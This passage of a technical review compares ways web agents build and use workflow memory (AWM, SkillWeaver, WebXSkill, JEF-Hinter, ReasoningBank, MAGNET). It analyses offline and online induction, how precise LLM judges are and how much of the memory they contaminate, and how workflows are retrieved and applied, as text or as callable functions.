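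Nearly all of the agent's own attempts on Mind2Web contained an error, which also complicates the trade-off. Online AWM completed 4.0% of the cross-task set, or about ten tasks. Each website has a separate memory, so if the judge had accepted only those ten attempts, most sites would have had no workflows. Either the judge accepted many flawed attempts, or much of the online score came from the prompt format. The published results don't show which. Flawed attempts may well have been useful, since an attempt with one wrong step out of seven can still contain a good search routine, and Mind2Web marks some valid actions as wrong.

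Mind2Web also makes flawed attempts more useful, because a wrong click doesn't affect the pages that follow. On a live website, a wrong click might affect those pages, and much less of the attempt would then be worth keeping. The nearly equal results for offline and online induction may therefore not carry over to live sites.

Combining the two did not bring the improvement one might expect from using prepared workflows for the first tasks and then the agent's own to adapt the memory to the site. Wang and colleagues describe the combined scores as lying between those of the separate procedures. That holds for step success on two of the three sets, but on the cross-website set the combination scored slightly below both. On the cross-task set, the combination completed about four tasks, compared with twelve offline and ten online.

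They suggest that the two sets of workflows are not fully compatible, and that the offline ones reduced both the quality of the online ones and the agent's use of them. An agent with prepared workflows in its prompt will tend to follow them, so anything unsuitable in them may carry over into its attempts and the workflows it induces from those attempts. A simpler explanation is that two overlapping collections in one prompt give the agent more text to read and more near-duplicates to choose from. Building the online workflows without the offline ones in the prompt, and merging the collections afterwards, would help tell these explanations apart.

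### Order, parallel running and cost

For anyone deploying an agent, the practical differences may matter more than a point or two of step success.

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Trajectories for the site | Nothing |
| Memory at the first task | Complete | Empty |
| Effect of task order | None | Earlier tasks determine the memory for later ones |
| Running tasks in parallel | Possible | Each task waits for the one before it |
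| Cost of building the memory | Once per site | A judge call for every task and an induction call for every accepted attempt |

The online agent starts with an empty memory, which creates a "cold start" problem. On WebArena's map site, its success rate rose over roughly the first 40 tasks and then levelled off, so someone who sends an agent to a site five times would see little of that improvement.

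The order of tasks matters because early successes make later ones more likely. If the zip-code task on the map site had come before AWM had a workflow for finding a place, the agent would have had to solve it unaided, and a failure would have added nothing to the memory. Two agents that attempt the same tasks in different orders can therefore finish with different workflows and scores.

Hajimiri and colleagues point out that online induction also prevents tasks from running in parallel and makes faults harder to repair. An agent without a memory that changes between tasks can run on many machines at once, and N machines can cut the total time to as little as 1/N. With online induction, task t + 1 needs the memory that task t leaves behind, so the tasks must run in order. If a page times out, a plain agent can rerun that task alone. With online induction, every later task has by then used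 a memory that lacks the workflow the failed task might have supplied, so a proper repair means restarting the whole sequence. In their own experiments, they reran a task immediately whenever they noticed an infrastructure failure.

They made these points in favour of agents with no memory module, but a finished offline memory has the same advantages. It doesn't change during use, so the tasks are still independent of one another. An online system could recover some of the speed by running tasks in batches and updating the memory only between batches, but tasks couldn't then use anything learned from others in the same batch.

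### Preparing examples without annotators

Offline induction has an obvious bottleneck in the supply of good trajectories, and paying people to record them for every website is expensive. One alternative is to let the agent practise before anyone uses it. Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWeaver*, set an agent loose on a new website without test tasks or human demonstrations. The process runs as follows:

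1. A language model looks at a page and proposes a short, reusable task that the library doesn't cover yet, such as identifying a pill by its imprint and colour.
2. The agent attempts the task, and a judge decides from the actions, screenshots and visible changes whether it succeeded.
3. From a successful attempt, a language model writes a Python function that performs the routine, a callable workflow.
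4. The system tests the function, with inputs that a language model makes up where needed, and debugs it.

The agent can use the functions it already has while it practises, so later functions sometimes combine earlier ones. Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues ran 160 iterations of practice or testing on each site with GPT-4o. The resulting library raised the success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%. On four live websites, the rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, or about nine more of the 57 tasks. It did not improve on the car website, where the functions helped the agent reach the right final page in four of the nine attempts, but the agent then failed at the last steps.

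Practice on this scale is expensive relative to how much the library was then used. For each test task, the agent practiced for about one iteration across WebArena's five sites and about eleven on the live sites. Because of the expense, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues tested only four of the 136 websites in their live benchmark, choosing sites with at least eight tasks each. The expense per task would be much lower if thousands of users shared the same library.

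Practising on live websites can also do harm, so Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues instructed the agent to avoid actions with side effects, such as creating accounts or contacting people. But an agent that may not place an order or send a message can't practise the final steps of those tasks. The restriction would be unnecessary on a private copy of a website, like the ones in WebArena.

A system can also extract routines from a large set of attempts at made-up tasks. *WebXSkill* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started from about 2,500 trajectories in which an agent carried out tasks that a model had invented for each benchmark website. A language model picked out reusable sequences from each trajectory, replaced specific values with parameters, and added an explanation to every step. The system then merged duplicates, ran each routine in a test environment, and discarded those that failed, which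 left 591 routines. With GPT-5, these routines helped raise the success rate on a 154-task subset of WebArena from 59.7% to 69.5%.

Artificial tasks might miss what real users want. To check, Wang, Wu and colleagues built a second library from trajectories on the test tasks themselves, which should have given it an unfair advantage. It reached 68.2%, solving two fewer tasks than the library built from artificial tasks. The test-derived library was about 17 points better on GitLab and 16 points worse on the discussion forum, though with so few tasks per site some of this must be chance. Near-copies of the test tasks don't explain the artificial library's result, since it scored 68.8% when rebuilt without 196 artificial tasks that closely resembled test tasks.

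More trajectories helped, with diminishing returns:

| Share of the artificial trajectories | Routines | Tasks that used a routine | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 105 | 26.6% | 62.8% |
| 50% | 222 | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| 75% | 474 | 51.9% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 591 | 70.8% | 69.5% |

Adding the last quarter of the trajectories made the agent use routines much more often, but it completed only one more task. Checking the routines mattered more. When Wang, Wu and colleagues skipped that step, success fell to 55.2%, below that of the agent with no routines. Annotated examples are attractive because they are correct. Artificial examples are easy to produce, but their correctness has to be ensured another way.

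Coverage remains a weakness of any approach in which a model chooses the tasks. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that over 60% of SkillWeaver's functions only retrieve information from pages, and that the agent called 8.2% of the functions during testing. They acknowledge that their own library has few routines for sites that its task-generating system covers poorly.

Logs of earlier runs avoid this problem when they come from work the agent will do again. *JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal et al., 2025) turns such logs into hints, which are short pieces of advice rather than full workflows. It uses failed runs as well as successful ones, whereas AWM discards failures. For example, a hint can warn against a navigation bar that the agent repeatedly clicked by mistake, or recommend holding the Ctrl key to select several items in a list if that worked before. The system can work from one attempt, compare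 two, or look for patterns across many. An earlier method, AutoGuide, needs both a success and a failure at the same task, so it produces nothing for tasks the agent has always failed.

A log of a long task may contain more than 20 pages, each of which can exceed 10,000 tokens. To shorten it, JEF-Hinter has a language model mark the decisive moments. The system then keeps all the actions and reasoning but only the pages around those moments, which cuts the text by 80% to 95%. Because no hint depends on another, the system can write them all in parallel, which online induction cannot do.

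Nekoei and colleagues report that the hints outperformed both an agent without them and their version of AutoGuide on three web benchmarks, and that they were more broadly useful than documentation or hints written by people. The tests suit the method because, on two of the benchmarks, the logs came from the same tasks as the tests, with different details. The hint writer also sees the reward for each attempt, which on a benchmark shows whether the attempt succeeded. Logs from ordinary use may not include this information, in which case a judge would have to decide whether each attempt succeeded and would make some mistakes.

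JEF-Hinter also accepts human demonstrations, like those in Mind2Web's training set. If a company wants an agent to file expense claims, one recording by an experienced employee covers the right task, is probably correct, and can include the final submission, which an exploring agent has to avoid.

However, a single recording is poorly suited to AWM's induction prompt because it gives the model nothing to compare. A recording of clicks and pages also leaves out the person's reasons, so it may not show why the employee chose one cost centre over another. Recordings also take up storage space, with the screenshots and HTML for one Mind2Web trajectory totalling about 0.3 GB, according to Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues.

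Preparing the memory in advance also lets one model build it for another to use. Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues gave the functions written with GPT-4o to an agent running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and its success rate on WebArena rose from 9.2% to 14.1%. Nekoei and colleagues likewise allow a larger model to write the hints, since it runs only once. In AWM's online procedure, by contrast, a weak agent learns only from its own successes, which may be few.

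### Frequent, rare and first visits

Offline induction suits a website that an agent visits often and that rarely changes. The work of collecting and checking examples is spread over many tasks, which the agent can run in parallel from the first day. The main risk is that the examples no longer match the work, as with Amazon's job applications. Online induction is reasonable when tasks are frequent but hard to predict, provided they can run one at a time and the judge is reliable enough.

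Neither procedure helps much on rarely visited sites. Hajimiri and colleagues note that preparation isn't worth the effort there, and that the site may have changed by the time the agent returns. Online induction starts with no workflows and gets too few tasks to make up for it. An agent without workflow memory may well be the sensible option, especially with a strong model.

On its first visit to a website, an agent has no online memory for that site yet. Unless it has practiced there beforehand, any help from memory has to come from tasks on other websites. The online scores for unfamiliar websites on Mind2Web are averages over a series of tasks on each site, so they don't show how the agent did on the first task.

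Wang, Wu and colleagues have the most encouraging evidence for this kind of transfer. They gave GPT-5 only the routines from WebArena's sites, as instructions to read, and tested it on 11 live websites. It completed 85.1% of tasks, compared with 71.9% without routines. A relevance search selected the routines for this agent, whereas AWM's agent received a random selection. Routines made for the live sites themselves did slightly worse in the same form, at 82.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from general advice on how to approach a task, and less from knowledge of a particular site.

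Transfer between environments can also fail. In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built memories in one environment, froze them, and used them in another. The memories usually helped when moved between different kinds of software tools, such as a file system and a travel booking service. Between types of household task in the text game ALFWorld, the effect was less consistent and often neutral or negative. They suggest that the tool tasks share a procedure, while the household tasks differ more in what they require. In the tool tasks, the agent checks the current state, uses one result to choose the next call, and verifies the outcome. None of these tests involved clicking through web pages, but the same reasoning would favour taking a new shop's first workflows from other shops.

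## Deciding which attempts to learn from

A benchmark can check whether an attempt succeeded, but an agent working for a real customer has no known correct answer to compare against. If the agent reports that the cheapest desk lamp costs $14, nothing on the website confirms it. Online induction still has to separate successes from failures, and AWM relies only on the judge's verdict to do this.

### What the judge reads

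Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, developed the evaluator that AWM uses as its judge. For a web task, its prompt contains:

- the user's instruction
- the list of actions the agent took
- the last page, as a screenshot or a written description
- the agent's reply to the user

The prompt distinguishes three kinds of task. If the user wants information, the agent must give it in the reply or say that it isn't available. The judge must also consider whether the agent's actions were sufficient, so an agent that lists a shop's most-searched items without sorting by number of searches has probably failed. If the user wants a particular page or a change to the site, the judge should ignore the reply and examine the actions and the last page. The judge then writes out its reasoning and ends with "success" or "failure".

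This works for the desk lamp, because the last page is the sorted list with the price on it. It works less well if the customer asks how much they spent on lamps last year. The agent might open three orders and add up the amounts, but the last page shows only the third, so the judge can't check whether the agent read the other two amounts correctly or made them up.

Hajimiri and colleagues describe this gap and say that the judge also doesn't see the elements the agent touched. That is only partly true of Pan and colleagues' prompt, since the action history records clicks. But an entry such as "click [304]" means little without the page on which 304 appeared.

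The judge therefore works from a small fraction of what the agent read. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) use the same judge prompt for a different kind of memory and run AWM for comparison. Judging took about 2,500 tokens per task, compared with about 54,000 for the agent's own steps. Pan and colleagues left out the earlier pages because preliminary tests showed no benefit from including them. They suspected that models of the time handled long inputs poorly, which is less of a problem now.

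Their best judge agreed with WebArena's ground-truth evaluator on 82.1% of attempts, but a judge that labeled every attempt a failure would have agreed on about 85%, because the agent they tested completed only about 15% of the tasks. Precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, is a more useful measure for workflow memory. If each accepted attempt leads to one induction, contamination is the remainder, so a judge with 70% precision produces 30% contamination.

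Pan and colleagues also tested the judge as a way to decide when an agent should retry a task. Rejecting a success did more harm there than accepting a failure, because an agent that retried a task it had already solved nearly always failed the second time. For workflow memory, accepting a failure is worse, because it can give the agent a bad workflow on every later task, while rejecting a success loses only one possible workflow.

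### How many workflows come from failures

To measure contamination, Hajimiri and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of the ground-truth evaluator on three WebArena sites. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Model | Site | Inductions | From failed attempts | Workflows left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Shopping | 105.7 | 49.5% | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Admin | 99.7 | 42.1% | 48.3 |
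| Gemini 3 Flash | Reddit | 45.7 | 10.9% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Shopping | 78.3 | 52.3% | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Admin | 50.0 | 42.0% | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Reddit | 31.3 | 19.1% | 13.7 |

Admin is the administration side of the shop, and Reddit is the discussion forum.

The last column is much smaller than the number of inductions because the code Hajimiri and colleagues used discards a new workflow if it overlaps in meaning with a stored one. This keeps the memory short but doesn't remove errors, since a wrong workflow passes the check if it resembles nothing in the memory. If a wrong workflow arrives first, the check may also discard a correct one that serves the same purpose. Hajimiri and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining workflows came from failed attempts, so the final memory could be more or less contaminated than the table suggests.

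A workflow from a failed attempt can still have correct steps, so contamination also differs from the share of workflows that are wrong. One stored shopping workflow is to open the account page, open the full order history and send a summary. It could have come from an agent that read every page of the history or from one that stopped after the first. The steps are correct but leave out how many pages to read, so the second agent's mistake doesn't appear in them.

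The ground-truth evaluator makes mistakes too. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 attempts from five web benchmarks. Only 55.9% of the attempts that the experts considered successful passed the benchmarks' own rules. Some of the attempts marked as failed in the table were therefore probably successes. These are likely to be especially common among attempts that the judge accepted, since a valid but unexpected solution would satisfy a judge and fail a rigid rule.

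Expert labels give a lower but still substantial estimate. Lù and colleagues tested two versions of Pan and colleagues' judge, both running on GPT-4o. Their precision on WebArena was 67.6% and 68.8%, meaning that nearly a third of the attempts the judges accepted had failed. The agents and the selection of tasks were different, so the evaluator can't account for the whole gap between this figure and the 49.5% for Shopping.

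Human recordings used for offline induction also need checking. Pan and colleagues examined demonstrations from a large collection of Android phone tasks and found that about 36% were unsuccessful. People had stopped early, done the wrong task or got a detail wrong. A developer could run a judge over the recordings before building workflows from them.

### Why contamination depends on the agent

A judge's precision depends on how many successes there are to find. If p is the agent's success rate, T the share of true successes that the judge accepts, and F the share of failures that it accepts, then:

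Precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Hajimiri and colleagues don't report T and F, but their figures allow an estimate. For Gemini 3 Flash on Shopping, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The agent with AWM completed 41.2% of the 187 tasks, which gives 77 successes and 110 failures.
2. Of the 105.7 inductions, 49.5% came from failures. That is 52.3 from failures and 53.4 from successes.
3. Assuming at most one induction per task, T = 53.4 / 77 ≈ 0.69 and F = 52.3 / 110 ≈ 0.48.

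The judge accepted about seven in ten successes and nearly half of the failures. If a weaker agent completed only 20% of its tasks and the judge stayed the same, then out of 100 attempts the judge would accept about 14 of the 20 successes and 38 of the 80 failures. Contamination would rise to about 73%. With an agent that completed 80% of its tasks, it would fall to about 15%.

The same calculation for the other runs separates the judge's contribution from the agent's:

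| Model | Site | Agent's success rate (p) | Successes accepted (T) | Failures accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Shopping | 41.2% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Admin | 47.4% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Reddit | 47.5% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Shopping | 29.9% | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Admin | 32.2% | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Reddit | 29.6% | 0.81 | 0.08 |

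On Shopping, the judge accepted 31% of failed attempts with GPT-5.4-mini and 48% with Gemini 3 Flash. Contamination was still slightly higher with GPT-5.4-mini, because that agent failed more often and there were more failed attempts for the judge to accept.

In online induction, a weak agent has the most to gain from workflows but also stores the highest proportion of bad ones. The calculation assumes that T and F stay fixed when the agent changes, which is unlikely to be exactly true. A weak agent's failures may be more obvious than a strong agent's, and so easier for a judge to catch. That might be why the judge accepted fewer failures with GPT-5.4-mini, although the judge may also have been stricter.

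Reddit stands out because the judge accepted fewer than one in ten failed attempts there with either model, plausibly because many forum tasks end with a visible result on the last page, such as a new post. Many shopping and administration tasks ask for figures that the agent has to collect from several pages, which leaves the judge with less evidence.

### Would a better judge help?

Hajimiri and colleagues argue that a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem if given the same partial input, because the evidence it needs would still be missing. They also doubt that supplying the whole trajectory is practical. They estimate that the trajectory of a ten-step task on pages with a lot of content would take hundreds of thousands of tokens, which would make judging more expensive than the attempt itself.

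An experiment outside the web supports the first part of this argument. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a fault into one step of each. Some faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that received only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged correct runs at the same rate. Its input was identical for the faulty and correct versions of a run, so even a better model could not have told them apart. When told to check each step, the same model found every fault of these types and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. A judge of real browsing would not do this well, because the support desk is much tidier than a website and each faulty run had a single inserted fault.

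Missing evidence explains only some of the errors that judges make about web agents. Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each of their judges. With the GPT-4 judges, about half came from faulty reasoning and about 30% from tasks whose wording or success criteria were ambiguous. In one case, the last page showed an error message about the agent's failed attempt to copy a repository, and every judge overlooked it. A better model could avoid such errors without seeing more pages.

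Newer judges do seem to be more precise. In Lù and colleagues' tests, the best of twelve language-model judges reached 69.8% precision across the five benchmarks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested later models on 292 attempts from the same collection, 32% of them successful. For each step, these judges received only the web address, the action and up to 400 characters of the agent's reasoning. The judges that write out an answer, as AWM's does, had a precision of 77% to 89%. They achieved this by being strict, accepting only 35% to 65% of the successful attempts. A small model called Kev-4B, which outputs a probability instead, accepted 88% of the successful attempts at its default threshold, but its precision was only 65.3%. A developer could raise that threshold to get fewer workflows, with a smaller share of them from failed attempts.

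Converting these results into T and F gives a rough idea of what such judges would do to a workflow memory. The third judge in this table is hypothetical, with values inside the ranges for the newer judges, because the precision and recall figures are separate ranges:

| Judge | Successes accepted (T) | Failures accepted (F) | Contamination if the agent completes 41.2% of tasks | Contamination if it completes 20% |
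|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM's, with Gemini 3 Flash on Shopping | 0.69 | 0.48 | 50% | 73% |
| Kev-4B | 0.88 | 0.22 | 26% | 50% |
| Hypothetical strict judge | 0.50 | 0.06 | 14% | 32% |

The comparison isn't exact, since the first row relies on WebArena's rules and the others on expert labels, and the agents and tasks differ. But the results differ enough to suggest that Hajimiri and colleagues' claim is too pessimistic if it means that better judges can't help. A strict judge can reject an attempt for missing evidence without determining whether it succeeded.

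A strict judge slows learning, but perhaps not by much on a site with many tasks. On Shopping, a judge that accepted half of the 77 successes would still have supplied about 38 good attempts in a single run. Strictness would slow learning more on a site with few tasks or with a very weak agent, where the memory might stay empty for a long time. The judge might also reject the same kinds of success every time, such as tasks that need several pages, so that the memory never covers them.

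The judge's underlying model affects this balance. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on 931 attempts by phone agents. On attempts that nearly all the methods misjudged, different underlying models made opposite kinds of error, and one tended to reject successes. Switching the judge's model may therefore change what enters the memory, even if the prompt stays the same. Judges that did better on the benchmark also produced better agents when they supplied the reward for training.

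Giving the judge more pages has produced less clear results. Lù and colleagues tested NNetNav, a judge that receives a summary of how the page changed at every step. Its precision was 52.5% with Llama 3.3. Their own simpler judge, which used the same model but received only the final page and the agent's reasoning, reached 67.7%. Information about more pages therefore doesn't guarantee better verdicts. The pages could still be useful, since the two judges also differ in their prompts and scoring, and a summary can omit important details.

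Showing the judge the last page also made little difference. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, removing both the screenshot and the accessibility tree lowered precision from between 61.5% and 64.5% to 60.7%. The judge was apparently relying mostly on the agent's own account of what it had done, which is a poor basis for catching an agent that is confidently wrong.

Showing the judge every page takes many tokens, but probably fewer than Hajimiri and colleagues suggest. The agent reads each page before acting on it, so a judge that reads every page once should need about as many tokens as the agent did, or fewer. In their runs of AWM with Gemini 3 Flash, the agent's prompts averaged about 64,000 tokens per Shopping task and 135,000 per Admin task, including instructions and workflows. Judging with all the pages might therefore double the tokens used per task. Trimming the log as JEF-Hinter does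 could reduce this considerably if it kept the pages the judge needs.

### Learning from failures as well

AWM discards every attempt that the judge rejects, though a failure can contain useful information. If an agent gave the wrong date for a customer's first purchase because it looked only at the list of recent orders, a note to open the full order history would help next time. Ouyang and colleagues designed ReasoningBank to collect advice of this kind. Its memory consists of short lessons instead of workflows, and each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. For every task, the system does the following:

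1. It finds the past attempt whose instruction most resembles the new one and puts the lessons from that attempt into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent attempts the task. At each step, it first has to say whether it wants to use each lesson.
3. The judge labels the attempt a success or a failure.
4. A language model writes up to three lessons. After a success, it explains why the approach worked. After a failure, it looks for the cause and describes how to avoid it.
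5. The system adds the lessons to the memory and never removes any.

The lessons are deliberately general. For example, a failed product search might lead to advice to use more precise search terms and the site's filters. The lesson writer works from the agent's reasoning and actions because the full pages would be too long. If the agent misread a page, the writer may well repeat the mistake.

Ouyang and colleagues tested the value of failures on WebArena's shopping tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

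| Memory | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse (whole trajectories) | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

Without memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the tasks. Most of ReasoningBank's gain therefore came from successes, and failures added another 3.2 points, or six tasks out of 187. When Hajimiri and colleagues ran ReasoningBank three times on the same site, the standard deviation of its success rate was between 0.8 and 3.9 points depending on the model, so this six-task gain could be chance. AWM's fall of four tasks could be chance too, although it makes sense that including failures would lower AWM's success rate, because its induction prompt is designed to extract reusable routines and has no place for a warning.

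Learning from failures doesn't remove the need for an accurate judge. In ReasoningBank, the verdict decides whether a lesson recommends an approach or warns against it, and Hajimiri and colleagues found that it was often wrong. The last column in this table is calculated from their counts:

| Model | Site | Labelled success but failed | Labelled failure but succeeded | Verdicts that were correct |
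|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Shopping | 52.9% | 40.7% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Admin | 42.6% | 40.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Reddit | 30.2% | 25.3% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Shopping | 59.5% | 18.4% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Admin | 48.1% | 25.2% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Reddit | 60.0% | 17.4% | 75% |

With Gemini 3 Flash on Shopping, the judge did little better than chance. About four in ten of the attempts it called failures had succeeded. AWM would have discarded those attempts. ReasoningBank prompts the lesson writer to find a mistake in each one, and the resulting warning may steer the agent away from a good approach.

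Ouyang and colleagues maintain that their method tolerates such errors. They measured their own judge's accuracy on Shopping at 72.7%, then simulated other accuracy levels by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Success rates were similar when between 70% and 90% of the labels were correct, and highest when all of them were. The 53% calculated from Hajimiri and colleagues' data is well below that range. Part of the difference may come from the evaluators, since the ReasoningBank code includes its own version of WebArena's checks, while Hajimiri and colleagues used the standard one.

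Randomly flipped labels are also an easier test than a real judge's errors. If a judge mislabels one attempt in ten at random, most lessons from similar tasks will still be right. But a real judge tends to repeat the same mistake. If it can't detect whether an agent read every page of an order history, it may accept every attempt that stopped after the first page, and the memory will then contain several wrong lessons that agree with one another.

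Comparing several attempts at the same task reduces dependence on the verdict. In an extension of ReasoningBank, the agent makes up to five attempts, and a language model looks for what distinguishes the better ones without being told which succeeded. With five attempts per task and a model choosing the best answer, the success rate on Shopping was 55.1%, compared with 52.4% when the lessons came from each attempt separately. The difference is five tasks, and the approach requires several times as much browsing. Comparison also can't reveal a mistake that all five attempts share.

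*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation* (2026) draws tips from recoveries as well as failures. For example, a tip could preserve how the agent handled the out-of-stock dog lead, which AWM's prompt left out of the workflow.

A judge can also assess individual steps instead of whole attempts. Pan and colleagues did this for iPhone tasks, giving the judge descriptions of the screen before and after each action and asking whether the action had brought the agent closer to its goal. People agreed with 43 of the 50 verdicts they checked. Pan and colleagues then trained an agent on only the steps that the judge approved, and it completed 14 of 52 test tasks. An agent trained on all the steps completed 11, and the original agent completed 8. This training changed the model's weights and did not build a memory, but the same filter could let AWM keep a sound search routine from an attempt that later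 failed at the checkout. The judge would also receive the intermediate pages two at a time, so no single call would have to contain the whole trajectory.

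## Storing, retrieving and applying workflows

AWM stores its workflows as plain text, with a separate collection for each website. Under the code's setup instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *AWM* reproduces, users run the WebArena pipeline on one site at a time, so an agent working on the shopping site never reads the workflows for GitLab. Wang and colleagues grouped the workflows this way to keep each collection small and relevant to the tasks.

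Suppose that the shop's collection includes "search for a product and sort the results", and a customer asks for the cheapest kettle. The agent would use the workflow like this:

1. The program that runs the agent puts the workflow into the prompt, along with the customer's instruction and the current page.
2. The front page has a search box [17]. The workflow's first step is fill({search-box}, {product-name}), so the agent writes fill('17', 'kettle').
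3. The agent reads the workflow again together with the updated page. Nothing marks which step it has reached, so it has to work this out from its earlier actions. It clicks the search button [18].
4. The results page has a sort menu [97], and the agent selects "Price: low to high".
5. The workflow ends here. The cheapest result is a packet of kettle descaler, which the agent has to notice for itself.

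The agent takes the order of the actions from the workflow and the element numbers from the page. It makes a new decision at every step, so it can skip part of the workflow or abandon it.

### The whole collection or the closest match

AWM selects workflows mostly by website, though the paper's abstract mentions "selectively providing workflows to the agent". An independent review of the code that Wang and colleagues released, last updated in June 2026, found no finer selection. On WebArena, the program appends the site's whole workflow file to the system message, which contains the agent's standing instructions. On Mind2Web, it turns the whole file into an example that the agent reads before each test item.

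Hajimiri and colleagues describe AWM differently, as a method that retrieves the closest workflow and inserts it into the prompt at every step. They ran the copy of AWM included with the code for Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a later method from AWM's research group, described in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (2025). That copy might work differently from the original.

The token counts suggest that the prompt contained the whole collection of workflows rather than a single one. With Gemini 3 Flash, the AWM agent read more prompt tokens per task than a plain agent with the same ten-step limit: about 8,000 more on Reddit, 17,000 on Shopping and 32,000 on Admin. The final memories increase in size in the same order, with about 17, 37 and 48 workflows. Spread over ten steps, the extra text on Shopping comes to more than 1,600 tokens per step, several times the length of any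 workflow printed in the AWM paper. Longer attempts or longer pages could explain part of the difference, but one short workflow probably couldn't explain all of it.

Loading every workflow is sensible when there are seven, because the agent can't miss the one it needs, but with 48 it has to find the useful one among many others at every step. The SteP agent, which used a handwritten library, did better with only the active routine in its prompt than with the whole library joined together, which is some reason to load workflows selectively.

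Retrieving only the closest workflow doesn't suit AWM very well, because its workflows are sub-routines and a task may need several. For example, finding the cheapest kettle and then reviewing a toaster bought last month requires one workflow for searching and another for reviews. Retrieving several workflows would help, as would retrieving again when the agent moves on to the next part of the task.

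A workflow that closely matches a task can also leave out something important. In an example from Hajimiri and colleagues, a customer wanted the highest-rated ceiling light within a budget above $1,000. The agent had a workflow called "Buy the highest-rated product", with steps for sorting the products and clicking the top result. It bought the wrong light because the workflow didn't cover ties in the ratings or the budget. A plain agent checked the ratings and prices and chose correctly. This is one run of one task, but it illustrates why similar wording doesn't guarantee that a workflow fits.

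Storage and retrieval also affect how a system should treat duplicates. If the whole collection goes into the prompt, every near-copy makes the prompt longer, so it helps to check for duplicates, as in the code that Hajimiri and colleagues used. A system that retrieves only a few workflows can keep several ways of doing the same thing.

### How MAGNET ranks workflows

MAGNET, the phone agent, stores each new workflow as a separate entry, even if it serves a similar purpose to an older one. Sun and colleagues retrieve workflows from this memory as follows:

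1. The system compares the meaning of the new instruction with the names of all the workflows and shortlists the N most similar.
2. It gives each workflow on the shortlist a retention score, R = exp(−g/n). Here n is the number of times the system has retrieved the workflow, and g is the number of retrievals of any kind since it last did so.
3. It sorts the shortlist by R, puts newer workflows first where scores are equal, and gives the top K to the agent.
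4. It updates n and g for the workflows it has just retrieved.

The score falls as a workflow goes unused, but it falls more slowly for one with a long history of use. For example, the shortlist for a shopping request might contain these three workflows:

| Workflow | Times retrieved (n) | Retrievals since last use (g) | Score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a product | 20 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Search and filter by price | 2 | 10 | 0.007 |
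| Search by brand (new) | 1 | 3 | 0.05 |

If K is one, the agent gets "Search for a product", even if the customer asked for a kettle under $30. Similarity determines which workflows make the shortlist, but not their order within it. The new workflow has a count of one because the paper's algorithm starts counts at one. The main text starts them at zero, which would require dividing by zero.

Each retrieval raises a workflow's score by increasing its count and resetting its gap, so an early favourite tends to stay at the top whether or not it works. A system could instead count the tasks that succeeded after it retrieved the workflow, but in real use it would need a judge to identify them. Sun and colleagues' results don't show whether ranking workflows by the score is better than using similarity alone.

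### Text to read or a function to call

MAGNET's planning prompt tells the model that it "may refer to" the workflows if they are relevant and helpful. AWM's text memory gives the agent the same freedom. Wang and colleagues also tested a stricter form, in which each workflow becomes a function that the agent can call like a built-in action. For example, a call to login(username, password) would run five actions:

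1. Click the username box.
2. Type the username.
3. Click the password box.
4. Type the password.
5. Click the submit button.

An agent following a text workflow would read the page and consult the model before each of these actions, whereas with a callable workflow it decides once to call the program, which then performs the actions.

Wang and colleagues added such functions to AWM on Mind2Web's cross-task set, using GPT-4. The text workflows stayed in the prompt, so the test measures what functions add to text:

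| Method | Element accuracy | Action F1 | Step success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM, text only | 50.6% | 57.3% | 45.1% | 4.8% |
| AWM, text and functions | 51.8% | 56.7% | 46.4% | 3.6% |

Step success rose by about 24 of roughly 1,840 steps, and task success fell by three of 252 tasks. Either change could be due to chance. The task success rates in the paper's text differ from those in its table, with the text giving 3.2% for both versions. By either set of figures, functions did not increase the number of completed tasks.

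The effect was small partly because the agent called functions in only 18.5% of the tasks. Wang and colleagues interpret this as resistance to using newly added actions. But the same routines were also available as text, so the agent had little need to call them. It may also have been right to avoid functions that didn't fit the page. Mind2Web is poorly suited to measuring the benefits of functions, because its scores don't improve when an agent queries the model less often.

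### Airports that appear midway

A fixed sequence of actions can fail when a website shows new options partway through, as in the flight-booking example. A traveller asks for a flight from New York, and the agent calls a book_flight function that enters all the details. After the function types "New York", the website opens a list of nearby airports. The next action has to choose one, but it was fixed before the list appeared, so the function may click an airport the traveller doesn't want, or nothing at all.

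In the text version of this workflow, the placeholder {best-popup-option} lets the agent read the list before choosing what to click. With a function, the agent would have to supply that value in advance. It could pass "JFK" if the traveller had named that airport, but not if the right choice depended on which airports the site offered.

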